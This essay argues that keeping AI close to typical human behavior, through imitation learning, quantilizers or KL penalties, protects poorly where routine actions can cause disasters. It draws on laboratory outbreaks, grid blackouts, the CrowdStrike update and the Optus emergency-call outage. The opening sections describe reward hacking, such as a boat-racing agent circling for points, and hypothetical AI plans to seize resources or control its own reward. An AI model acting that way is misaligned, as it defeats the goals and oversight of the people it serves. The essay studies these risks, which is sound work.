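# Why imitating typical human behavior is weak protection where ordinary actions can cause disasters

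## What does it mean to keep an AI close to typical human behavior?

In AI safety, anchoring means limiting how far an AI system's behavior may move from a reference, usually the behavior of people doing the same work. This reference is called the *base policy*. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a single choice, researchers also use the term base distribution. Some base policies come directly from records of what people did. Others are models trained on such records, so the AI stays close to a model of human behavior rather than to the behavior itself. In both cases, anchoring assumes that people rarely cause catastrophes in ordinary work, so a system that acts much as they do should rarely cause them either.

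Anchoring is a response to a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher score. The score is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that captures only part of what people want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that earned points by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race.

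*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers an explanation for why designers keep choosing scores that fail in this way. Designers pick a measure that works for the typical behavior they have in mind. Average vehicle speed, for example, goes along with short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do. Training then pushes the system into behavior the designer never pictured, where the score may no longer track the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues call it *reward hacking* when the system ends up serving the real goal worse than the base policy would have. Their remedy, like most in this literature, is to keep the system close to the base policy.

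### Copying, choosing and penalizing

The simplest way to keep an AI close to typical human behavior is to have it copy people. In *imitation learning*, engineers train a system to reproduce the actions that people took in recorded examples. If a driver turned right at a crossroads, the system learns to turn right at similar crossroads. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that the system is not, in general, supposed to outdo the expert it copies, and that it can pick up an imperfect expert's errors, particularly in edge cases. Success also depends on whether the recorded examples cover the situations that the system meets when it runs, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics.

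*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a precise guarantee for a cautious imitator that asks the human demonstrator for more data when it is unsure. If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, the theory puts an upper limit on how likely it is when the imitator acts instead. The guarantee offers no protection against events that were not already unlikely with the demonstrator acting.

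A copy can be no more useful than the people it copies, so a second approach lets the system choose among the things people might do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI summarizes in its post *New paper*. The agent starts with a base distribution of actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. Carey describes the agent as imitating people when q is 1 and becoming a pure optimizer over whatever people might conceivably do as q shrinks toward zero. For any q in between, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

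Large language models mostly meet anchoring as a penalty. Engineers begin with a model that has already learned to imitate human writing. They then train it to raise a proxy reward, often a score from another model that they fitted to people's preferences between answers, and subtract a charge for leaving the base policy:

training score = proxy reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

*KL divergence* measures, in units called nats, how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. A penalty based on this difference, weighted by β, is large when the new policy often takes actions that the base policy almost never takes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, most implementations used such a penalty as of 2026. The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization, in which the score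 keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

Practice is less settled where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training recipe, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several other projects that got better results without it. However, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty still helped keep training stable, though that team also periodically reset the base policy so that the model could keep improving. A base policy that moves along with training ties the model rather loosely to human behavior. So we can't assume that every current model is kept close to what people typically do.

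The penalty usually compares the two policies' choices one situation at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing *occupancy measures* instead, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. They point out that a system can choose much as a person would at every step and still drift into situations that people seldom reach.

### Bizarre actions and routine ones

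Keeping an AI close to typical human behavior is appealing because the plans that worry safety researchers most are strange ones, which people rarely carry out. MIRI gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates, which might do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. Hardly anyone working on cancer would try that, so the plan has a tiny probability in the base distribution, and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to pick it. The same reasoning applies to a system that would score highest by seizing resources or taking control of its own reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the KL penalty as engineers now apply it, but accepts that a tight enough penalty keeps a terrible outcome unlikely if it is unlikely under the base policy.

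That argument covers dangerous actions that are also *bizarre*, meaning that people doing the job would almost never take them, but not dangerous actions that are *routine*. A routine dangerous action follows the same procedure as thousands of others that went well, and the same sort of trained person does it for the same ordinary reason. Once in a long while it ends in disaster, because of some condition that the person did not know about or had no reason to check. The base policy rightly gives such an action a high probability, since taking it is the job, so an imitator copies it. A quantilizer may well rank it near the top because it gets the work done. The KL penalty is zero for taking it as often as people do.

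Researchers who work on anchoring know this. Cohen and colleagues say they need to trust the human demonstrators only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. That is a modest assumption when a catastrophe would require bizarre actions, but it assumes away the problem when ordinary actions could cause one. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers out of language models, one commenter considers a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with a more important weakness than the usual worry, filtering too hard for high scores.

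### Why the typical day is a poor guide

How much the danger of a routine action matters depends on the size of the rare loss, and people's intuitions about this are unreliable. Suppose that in two hypothetical jobs, a worker repeats one routine action, and a typical repetition costs the employer $10 in wasted time and materials. Nothing worse ever happens in the safe job, but each repetition in the risky job also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar loss.

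The median cost, the middle value when all the costs are sorted by size, is $10 in both jobs, so anyone who watches a typical day sees no difference. The average cost is $10 in the safe job, but in the risky job it is $10 plus one millionth of a billion dollars, or $1,010. This average, which weights each outcome by its probability, is the *expected harm* of the action. It is about a hundred times higher in the risky job, and 99% of it comes from an event that most of the workers will never see. Someone who performs the action 5,000 times a year for 40 years has roughly an 82% chance of retiring without the disaster.

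Records of human work can also miss the danger. A training set of 100,000 repetitions of the risky job has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case nothing in it distinguishes the risky job from the safe one. A system that learned the job perfectly from those records would be exactly as dangerous per action as the people were. If a company ran a thousand copies at the human pace, they would perform five million actions a year, and the company should expect about five losses a year of a billion dollars each. A thousand new human workers would do the same damage, so being no worse than people does not make the system safe in this job.

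Losses have a *heavy tail* when rare, extreme events account for much or most of the total harm. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, notes that a few large losses usually make up the largest part of what insurers pay out. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) contrasts such losses with height. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 meters, the most likely explanation is that each is 2.05 meters tall. When heavy-tailed losses add up to a ruinous total, the most likely explanation is a single enormous loss rather than a run of bad ones, so there may be no long series of small mishaps to serve as a warning.

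Real data show the same gap between the typical case and the average. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) examined 60,985 cases of damage from cyber incidents. Typical losses were fairly small and stable. The median stayed near €1,500 month after month, and the middle half of the losses ran from about €840 to €3,200. But the mean was far from the median, which suggests that a small number of very large losses made up much of the total.

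Some losses have even heavier tails. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) collects estimates of the tail index, which describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. For nuclear accidents, the estimates are about 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.65, a loss ten times larger is only about four and a half times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average than the one before. The average is therefore infinite in the mathematical model, although real losses are finite, and the paper notes that nobody can be certain which model generated a real dataset. But if the tail is anywhere near this heavy, the average of past losses is a poor estimate of the future average.

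### What makes a setting dangerous

In most jobs, an ordinary mistake does little harm. If a clerk misfiles a letter, the damage is usually limited to that letter. Four features of a workplace make it more likely that an ordinary action will cause a disaster.

Ordinary actions can cause disasters where damage can spread from person to person or from machine to machine, because the size of the loss no longer depends on the size of the action that began it. They can also cause disasters in systems with *tight coupling*, where the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly alters the rest and nobody has time to step in. It matters a great deal whether anyone can undo the action. A mistake that people can reverse within the hour seldom grows into a disaster, even in a system with many other faults.

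Of these features, late or missing feedback bears most directly on imitation. If the harm appears weeks later, or in another organization, the person who acted may never connect it to what they did. People then keep doing the dangerous thing in good faith and record it as a success. Laboratories, power and communication networks, and financial markets each have several of these features, though not always the same ones.

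After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on two such properties, tight coupling and interactive complexity. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short summary from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, describes interactive complexity as the condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. Perrow argued that where a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large accident that nobody could have predicted. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent. The main rival view came from research on "high-reliability organizations", which began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group studied US air traffic control,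 flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electric utility with a nuclear plant. The puzzle, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, was that these organizations ran hazardous and tightly coupled technology yet failed far less often than theory predicted.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticize both Perrow and the Berkeley group. They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups, which make a system more complex. Designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling between a system's parts. They also argue that the systems the Berkeley group picked were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough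 apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it does harm. If that is right, much of the safety in a controller's record comes from the spacing between aircraft, not from the controller's choices. An AI that learned those choices perfectly would lack that protection if it applied them where there was no such spacing.

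## How has routine laboratory work caused outbreaks?

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes depend on barriers to contain them. Filters clean the outgoing air, drains carry waste to treatment, and disinfectant kills what remains. While these barriers work, staff can do the same job every day and small mistakes have small consequences. If one fails unnoticed, staff carry on as before, and an action that was safe last week can start an outbreak. Accidents in the Soviet Union, Britain and China all seem to have happened roughly this way.

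### A filter, a drain and some old disinfectant

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the medical records. Independent scientists could not study the outbreak on site until 1992. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994) reconstructed the cases from a compensation list, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. They worked out where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in early April, and 60 of them had probably been in a narrow zone running from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely again that month. The team concluded that the pathogen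 had escaped from the facility.

What went wrong inside the facility is much less certain. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system and realized the mistake soon after. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* gives a longer version, in which a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note that it needed replacing, both ordinary things to do during maintenance. If the story is true, the disaster came from a failed handover, because work resumed before anyone acted on the note. But Alibekov dates the accident to 30 March, which doesn't fit the wind evidence, and Russia had still not let Western inspectors into the facility when Frontline reported on it. The filter is best treated as a plausible explanation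 from one insider.

The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease on farms in southern England is far better documented. The disease affects cattle, sheep and pigs. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health shared a site at Pirbright with a vaccine plant run by the company Merial. Genetic analysis in *Transmission pathways of foot-and-mouth disease virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* traced the outbreak to a strain that both laboratories handled.

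The government asked the biologist Brian Spratt to chair an inquiry. His *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) reported that investigators had found no gross breach of containment inside either laboratory and no defect in the air filtration. The most likely source was the drains. Merial's waste probably still contained live virus when it entered the pipes. The site's design allowed for this, because the pipes led to a final treatment plant and counted as part of the containment. But the pipes were old, and nobody seems to have given them regular, thorough inspections. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) lists cracked pipes, tree roots, unsealed manholes and heavy rain. Vehicles then probably carried contaminated soil off the site and past the first farm. Spratt stressed that nobody had proved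 this sequence of events and that perhaps nobody ever would.

If the sequence is right, no one on the site did anything out of the ordinary that month. The vaccine plant sent its waste down the drain as usual, and people drove over the ground above the pipes. An observer comparing that week's work with any other week's would have seen no reason to raise an alarm.

Several people did know part of the danger, though. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a second government review, found that the official who regulated the site knew live virus was probably reaching the drains but trusted the final treatment to deal with it. Merial's site director also knew, according to Spratt, but the institute's safety officer apparently did not. For several years, the institute, Merial and Defra, the responsible government department, had discussed replacing the pipes without finding the money.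 Defra's senior managers never heard about the weaknesses. Defra was also in an awkward position because it licensed the institute and was its largest customer.

The outbreak infected eight premises and led to the slaughter of 2,160 animals. Anderson puts the cost at £47 million for Defra and £100 million for the livestock industry. The maximum fine for breaching a laboratory's license was £5,000.

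On 19 November, less than two weeks after the government had allowed Merial to resume production, a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again. This time the drains contained it, because the government had insisted on improvements to them before renewing the license. The government had also required the two laboratories to agree on how they would share information, but they had not done so, and the institute did not know that Merial had restarted production.

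The accident in Lanzhou, China, involved an even simpler lapse. According to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*, an animal vaccine plant used expired disinfectant in July and August 2019. Its waste gas therefore still contained live bacteria, which drifted downwind to a veterinary research institute. The bacteria cause brucellosis, which people usually catch from livestock or unpasteurized dairy products.

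Nobody noticed until 28 November, when two students at the institute tested positive for antibodies. Within a month, 181 of 671 staff and students had tested positive, although only one of the 181 had symptoms. By the end of November 2020, another 10,528 people living nearby had tested positive, and 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements. A positive antibody test shows that someone was infected at some point, but not that they became ill. Some residents faced chronic illness, but the authorities did not publish details of the patients' condition.

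At least three months passed between the last use of the expired disinfectant and the first positive test. During that time, workers had no sign from outside the plant that anything was wrong. On video, disinfecting with an expired product looks the same as using a fresh one. Unless the records also included the date on the container, an AI trained on them could learn the procedure correctly without learning that expired disinfectant is a hazard.

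A similar but much smaller accident had happened decades earlier. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* describes a vaccine factory in Gerona, Spain, where ventilation and disinfection also failed. A 1987 investigation found 28 apparent acute infections among 164 workers, and the outbreak did not spread beyond the factory. The Lanzhou accident produced several hundred times as many positive tests. The difference was probably due more to where the air went and how many people lived there than to how badly the workers at either plant did their jobs.

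### What the accident counts show

Famous disasters are a biased sample, so wider counts are useful. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is a scoping review, which maps what others have already published. It covered journals, biosafety databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German, and found 94 usable reports describing 309 infections acquired in laboratories. Eight people died. The review also found 16 cases in which pathogens escaped containment, 12 of them into the outside environment.

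Procedural errors caused 69.3% of the infections, needle injuries 7.4% and spills 7.1%. The source was unknown in 9.1% of cases. The procedural error category is broad and includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and breaches that investigators only suspected. It also counts people rather than accidents. Of the about 214 people in the category, 150 had caught the same bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, many of them in a single outbreak among students and staff at teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 US states. Excluding infections with that bacterium, procedural errors caused about 41% of cases and were still the leading cause.

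The review lists procedural error as the cause of ten escapes and engineering as the cause of one, at Pirbright. It gives no cause for the other five. But the pipes at Pirbright leaked after people had put off replacing them for years, so whether an accident counts as human or mechanical depends partly on how far back the investigator looks.

Some of the procedural errors were closer to office work than to science. In 2014, staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. Blacksell and colleagues attribute this to weak inventory-keeping and knowledge lost between generations of staff. No one became infected. In 2015, US military laboratories discovered that they had shipped live anthrax that should have been dead. No infections were recorded.

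Canadian data suggest that training an AI only on the best people would give limited protection against such errors. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. Their expertise did not rule out infection, though nine cases are very few, and experienced staff may do more of the risky work.

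The United States has more systematic data on incidents involving its most dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold listed microbes and toxins to report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release here means any incident that exposes a worker or lets material past the first layer of containment. The program's annual report for 2024, the latest available, records 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth.

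The report adds that no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with these agents in regulated laboratories since the program began in 2003. This is a good record, but it covers only the listed agents and regulated laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in US laboratories between 2000 and 2021, and the plague bacterium is on the program's list. If both sources are right, those deaths either came before 2003 or happened outside the regulated work. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused half of all the infections in the review, is not on the list.

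### Why there is no accident rate per action

To compare an AI with human workers, we would want to know how often a routine laboratory action goes wrong. We can't calculate that rate because no count exists of either the accidents or the times people performed the action.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that none of the many earlier lists of such events is complete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents at all, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. In the review by Blacksell and colleagues, 238 of the 309 infections occurred in the United States, which probably reflects which countries publish reports more than where accidents happen. Some laboratory infections also go unrecognized because the same disease is circulating in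 the community, so nobody can tell where the worker caught it.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, extended the period to 2024 and analyzed 712 infections, more than twice the earlier figure. Three more years of data may explain some of the increase, as may differences in what the two reviews searched for and included. Because totals can vary this much between reviews, the number of published infections is an unreliable basis for estimating a rate.

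The number of safe actions is even harder to find, because laboratories have no reason to record each time that nothing happened. The US program had approved 8,902 people to handle its listed agents at the end of 2024, but it has no count of their actions. If each person performed 1,000 potentially risky actions a year, 273 releases would mean about one per 33,000 actions. If each performed 10,000, the rate would be about one per 326,000. Both guesses seem reasonable, yet the resulting rates differ by a factor of ten, and unreported releases add more uncertainty. Even less is known worldwide. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that the number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level is itself unknown, beyond being in the thousands.

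A rate per person can be calculated for the US, but it can be misleading. The same paper gives 639 reported releases from 2004 to 2010, about 91 a year, when roughly 10,600 people had approval. That is a little under one release per hundred people per year. The 2024 figures give about three per hundred. Either the accident rate in these laboratories more than tripled, or staff now report more of their accidents.

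Better reporting seems the more likely explanation for the rise in reported accidents. Eleven of the 639 earlier releases led to infections, and at the same rate about five of the 273 releases in 2024 would have done so. None did, as one would expect if the newer total includes many more trivial incidents. In that case, the rise is partly good news, but someone who took the reports at face value, or trained a system to minimize them, would draw the opposite conclusion.

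### How heavy the tail may be

Even a reliable accident rate wouldn't measure how large the accidents were. Blacksell and colleagues list 16 escapes and give the number of human cases for 11 of them. Six of those 11 infected nobody, so the median is zero. The mean is about 960 because Lanzhou accounts for more than 99% of the cases.

The eleven incidents are consistent with a heavy tail, but they are too few to estimate a tail index (how quickly accidents become rarer as they grow), as statisticians have done for nuclear accidents. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because the largest counts positive antibody tests while some of the others count people with symptoms.

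The record may also understate what could happen. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains that anthrax does not normally pass from person to person and that people mostly catch brucellosis from animals. In both Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou, the number of victims depended on the wind and on how many people lived in its path. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that the death toll at Sverdlovsk could have reached the hundreds of thousands had the wind blown toward the city. That number is speculation, but the same mistake on a different day could certainly have had a very different result. A disease that spreads between people is not limited in this way, because each case can produce more cases far from the laboratory.

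The closest examples in the review are three escapes of the SARS virus within nine months. In Singapore in August 2003 and in Taiwan that December, one person was infected each time and the virus spread no further, although dozens of others had been exposed. In Beijing in April 2004, there were 11 cases and 747 exposures. The review attributes all three escapes to procedural errors. As far as these records show, the type of error does not explain why the Beijing outbreak grew larger than the other two.

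### The dispute over pandemic risk

The possibility that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic became a pressing policy concern when scientists began to modify dangerous flu viruses. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* says the debate over those experiments showed the need to quantify risks and benefits before such work begins. It adds that doing this rigorously is itself a scientific challenge.

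The expected number of accidental pandemics per year is roughly the number of laboratories doing the work, times the yearly chance of an escape at each, times the chance that an escape spreads out of control. Disagreements about each factor multiply. If 50 laboratories each have a 1-in-500 chance of an escape per year, and an escape has a 1-in-10 chance of spreading out of control, the chance of a pandemic is 1% each year. If those chances are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the yearly risk from the same 50 laboratories is 1 in 20,000. These numbers are invented, but two careful people could easily reach estimates that far apart.

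The case for a low estimate rests on the US record. None of the 11 laboratory infections reported from 2004 to 2010 was fatal or spread to anyone else, and the program has had no cases of illness among the public since it began. On this view, the layers of containment work as intended, and most releases are minor and staff catch them early.

The risk could be higher, because 11 infections are a small sample. If each had carried a 20% chance of spreading, there would have been about a 9% chance that none spread. More importantly, the infections involved whatever microbes those laboratories were using, and many listed agents do not pass easily between people. The three SARS escapes may be a better guide for a contagious respiratory virus, and one of them grew into a cluster. But SARS is an imperfect stand-in for flu, and three escapes are an even smaller sample.

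Much of the dispute is therefore about which past accidents resemble the one people fear, and more reports of minor releases will not settle that. The US record gives good reason to think that an average release is harmless, but the dispute is over the rare harmful one, and the higher estimates of that risk are hard to rule out.

### Oversight in 2026

In the United States, the rules for dangerous pathogens still center on a list, which the government revised in January 2025. To hold a listed agent, a laboratory must register, pass an inspection and report incidents, and everyone with access must pass an FBI records check. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 organizations were registered. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year, though one organization newly agreed to a formal plan to correct serious problems.

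In June 2026, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published an analysis of how promptly laboratories received their inspection reports during 2025, a year in which funding lapsed at both of the departments that run the program. Prompt reports help laboratories fix faults sooner, but only if the inspections find those faults. Before the Pirbright outbreak, inspectors visited the site about once a year, but Anderson notes that the visits were not technical and did not involve testing any part of the facilities. Britain responded to the outbreak by moving inspections from Defra to the Health and Safety Executive, which also ended Defra's double role as regulator and customer.

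International rules are much looser. An international standard for managing biological risk has existed since 2019, but Blacksell and colleagues point out that accreditation requires substantial investment, which many laboratories cannot afford. They want formal reporting of accidents worldwide. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a more recent review of certification systems, also identifies a need for a global standard. For now, the country where an accident happens largely determines whether anyone outside the laboratory learns about it.

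## How have routine maintenance and updates cut off power and communications?

Unlike a laboratory accident, which can stay hidden for months, a blackout is obvious right away. Governments usually investigate large failures of power and communication networks, so the records often show what people did minute by minute and what condition the network was in at the time. These details help to show whether the same action would have been harmless on another day, which is mostly unclear for the laboratory accidents.

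### A skipped step in Arizona

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, the utility Arizona Public Service sent a technician to a substation to isolate a bank of capacitors, which increase the amount of power a line can carry. According to the investigation by FERC and NERC (2012), the US energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, he had done this kind of switching about a dozen times and had a written list of steps. A system operator read steps 6 to 16 aloud, the technician repeated each one, and the operator confirmed that the technician had understood.

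The technician completed step 6, but he was busy arranging for a crew to help him with a later step and wrote the time on the line for step 8 instead. When he looked at the list again a few minutes later, he went straight to step 9. Step 8 would have given the current a path around the capacitors. Without it, an electric arc formed as he cranked the next switch open. At 15:27:39 the arc grew long enough to cause a short circuit, and protective equipment shut down the whole 500-kilovolt line in 43 milliseconds, as designed.

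Losing that line should not have caused a blackout. Reliability standards require operators to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component, a requirement engineers call the *N-1 criterion*. The same line had shut down several times before, most recently on 7 July, without causing other failures. On 8 September the grid did not meet the criterion, and its operators didn't realize this.

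Once the line was out of service, its power instantly took other routes. Some of it went through two transformers in California's Coachella Valley owned by another utility, the Imperial Irrigation District. Their load jumped from about 83% of their normal limit to 130%. Imperial had set them to disconnect at about 127%, and both did so within 40 seconds. More transformers, lines and generators then disconnected. The disturbance took 11 minutes and cut off 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico, including all of San Diego. A customer is roughly one electricity meter, so probably two or three times as many people lost power.

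The people who might have stopped the cascade had less than 11 minutes, and most of them were missing important information. Arizona Public Service told the regional coordinator that it would restore the line within minutes. Its operators could not see that the two ends of the line were too far out of step to reconnect safely. The coordinator waited and gave no instructions. Imperial could not see in real time that the line had failed. Its plan for losing the two transformers involved starting extra turbines, but the quickest of these needed about ten minutes to reach full power, and the next transformer failed after four minutes.

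Imperial had a better opportunity to act 44 minutes before the line shut down, when its monitoring software calculated that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other and disconnect it too. The operator was not watching the software's display, and its alarms made no sound.

FERC and NERC also calculated what would have happened with 600 megawatts more generation in the Imperial Valley and 600 less in Arizona that afternoon. Losing the line would have loaded the two transformers to about 111% of their normal limit, well below the point at which they disconnected, so they would have stayed in service despite the technician's mistake. The investigators therefore put most of the blame on poor planning and poor awareness of real-time conditions, and treated the loss of the line as the trigger.

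### A tool left off in 2003

FERC and NERC point out that investigators had found the same two weaknesses behind a much larger blackout eight years earlier. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that about 50 million people lived in the area that lost power on 14 August 2003, which covered parts of eight US states and Ontario. Power took two days to return in some parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

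Staff at the organization overseeing part of the Midwestern grid switched off a monitoring tool for a routine repair and left it off afterward. Separately, the alarm system failed in the control room of an Ohio utility. Neither problem damaged the grid, and on a quiet day someone would probably have turned the tool back on before it was needed. But that afternoon several power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees.

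In its final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes of the blackout into four groups: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the coordinators. Trouble built up over the afternoon until the blackout began shortly after 4 pm, so operators had much longer to react than those in 2011. The extra time didn't help much because they didn't know that anything was wrong.

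Forgetting to turn a tool back on is also hard for a system to learn from if it is trained on logs of what staff did. The logs would include the repair, which was sensible, but not the step they left out, so the system would need some other way to learn that the job was unfinished.

### An update that looked like the earlier ones

On a power grid, failures spread because electricity from a failed line has to flow through other lines. Software can cause a similar result among computers with no direct connection if they all receive the same faulty file. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows computers "as part of regular operations", according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that the update crashed more than 8.5 million machines.

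The underlying fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for detecting suspicious behavior. As Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains, this type of rule had 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Testing missed the mismatch partly because the early rules accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it. The July update required the program to check that input, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing value.

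Someone sending out the July update would have had little reason to think it more dangerous than the earlier ones. It went to the same machines by the same route, and it differed in one field, which mattered only because of the old mismatch. The Hacker News (2024) reported that CrowdStrike called the cause a "confluence" of shortcomings.

Affected computers crashed before their owners could react. Withdrawing the file could protect machines that had not yet received it, but could not restore those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was roughly complete by then. The outage was large because many machines received the same file in a short time, which is the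 main argument for releasing updates in stages.

### A precaution that blocked emergency calls

The Australian telecommunications company Optus planned 18 firewall upgrades in 2025 and completed the first 15 without incident, according to Slashdot's *Ten Mistakes Marred Firewall Upgrade At Australian Telco, Contributing To Two Deaths*. The sixteenth, on 18 September, stopped many people from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. Optus commissioned an independent review from the executive Kerry Schott, which the trade newsletter CommsDay describes in detail in TelSoc's *News and Events*.

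An Optus engineer chose to isolate the firewall during the upgrade "to err on the side of caution", although this kind of firewall did not normally need isolating and staff had not done so in any of the six earlier upgrades of the same kind. Isolating it meant locking a gateway that carried calls, which is safe if staff divert the calls first. Optus did not clearly ask for the diversion in its instructions to its contractor, Nokia. Nokia then chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include that step, although staff had used a newer procedure at the same exchange a few weeks before. Nobody caught the problem in three peer reviews.

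Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly, then went through by other routes. Emergency calls recovered less easily because, for each one, the phone had to try to register again and determine whether to try another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology.

An earlier safety measure appears to have made this worse. Phones try to connect for a limited time before looking for an alternative. Optus had cut that limit to 10 seconds because the regulator was worried that some phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Other Australian networks allow between 150 and 600 seconds. The short limit seems to have made phones less likely to switch successfully to another company's network during the outage. Some phones also wasted time searching for 3G, which the networks had already shut down.

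During an Optus outage, 455 of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero failed. Of the 150 that connected, 66 went through other companies and 84 through another part of the Optus network. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reported that two deaths were related to emergency calls that did not connect.

This time the people responsible had hours to react. The first alert came within minutes, but Nokia assumed the planned work explained it. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated. Checks after the work showed more calls failing, and staff missed that too. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in particular states. From 10:13 am, five customers told Optus they could not reach Triple Zero. The call center's script focused on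 whether the caller was in immediate danger, and staff passed on none of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. At 2:20 pm it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

The mistake was easy to undo, but it still blocked emergency calls for almost 14 hours. Being able to reverse an action gives little protection if nobody realizes it is causing the harm.

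Schott counted at least ten mistakes at the two companies and blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineering blog post, notes that the technology industry at least claims to review incidents without blaming individuals, which this review did not do. If a few unusually careless people caused the outage, training an AI on better workers would largely solve the problem. But the engineer checked the plan with a colleague, and three peer reviews then let the faulty procedure through. That suggests the checks were routinely weak, in which case an AI trained on this team's records would probably have approved the change too.

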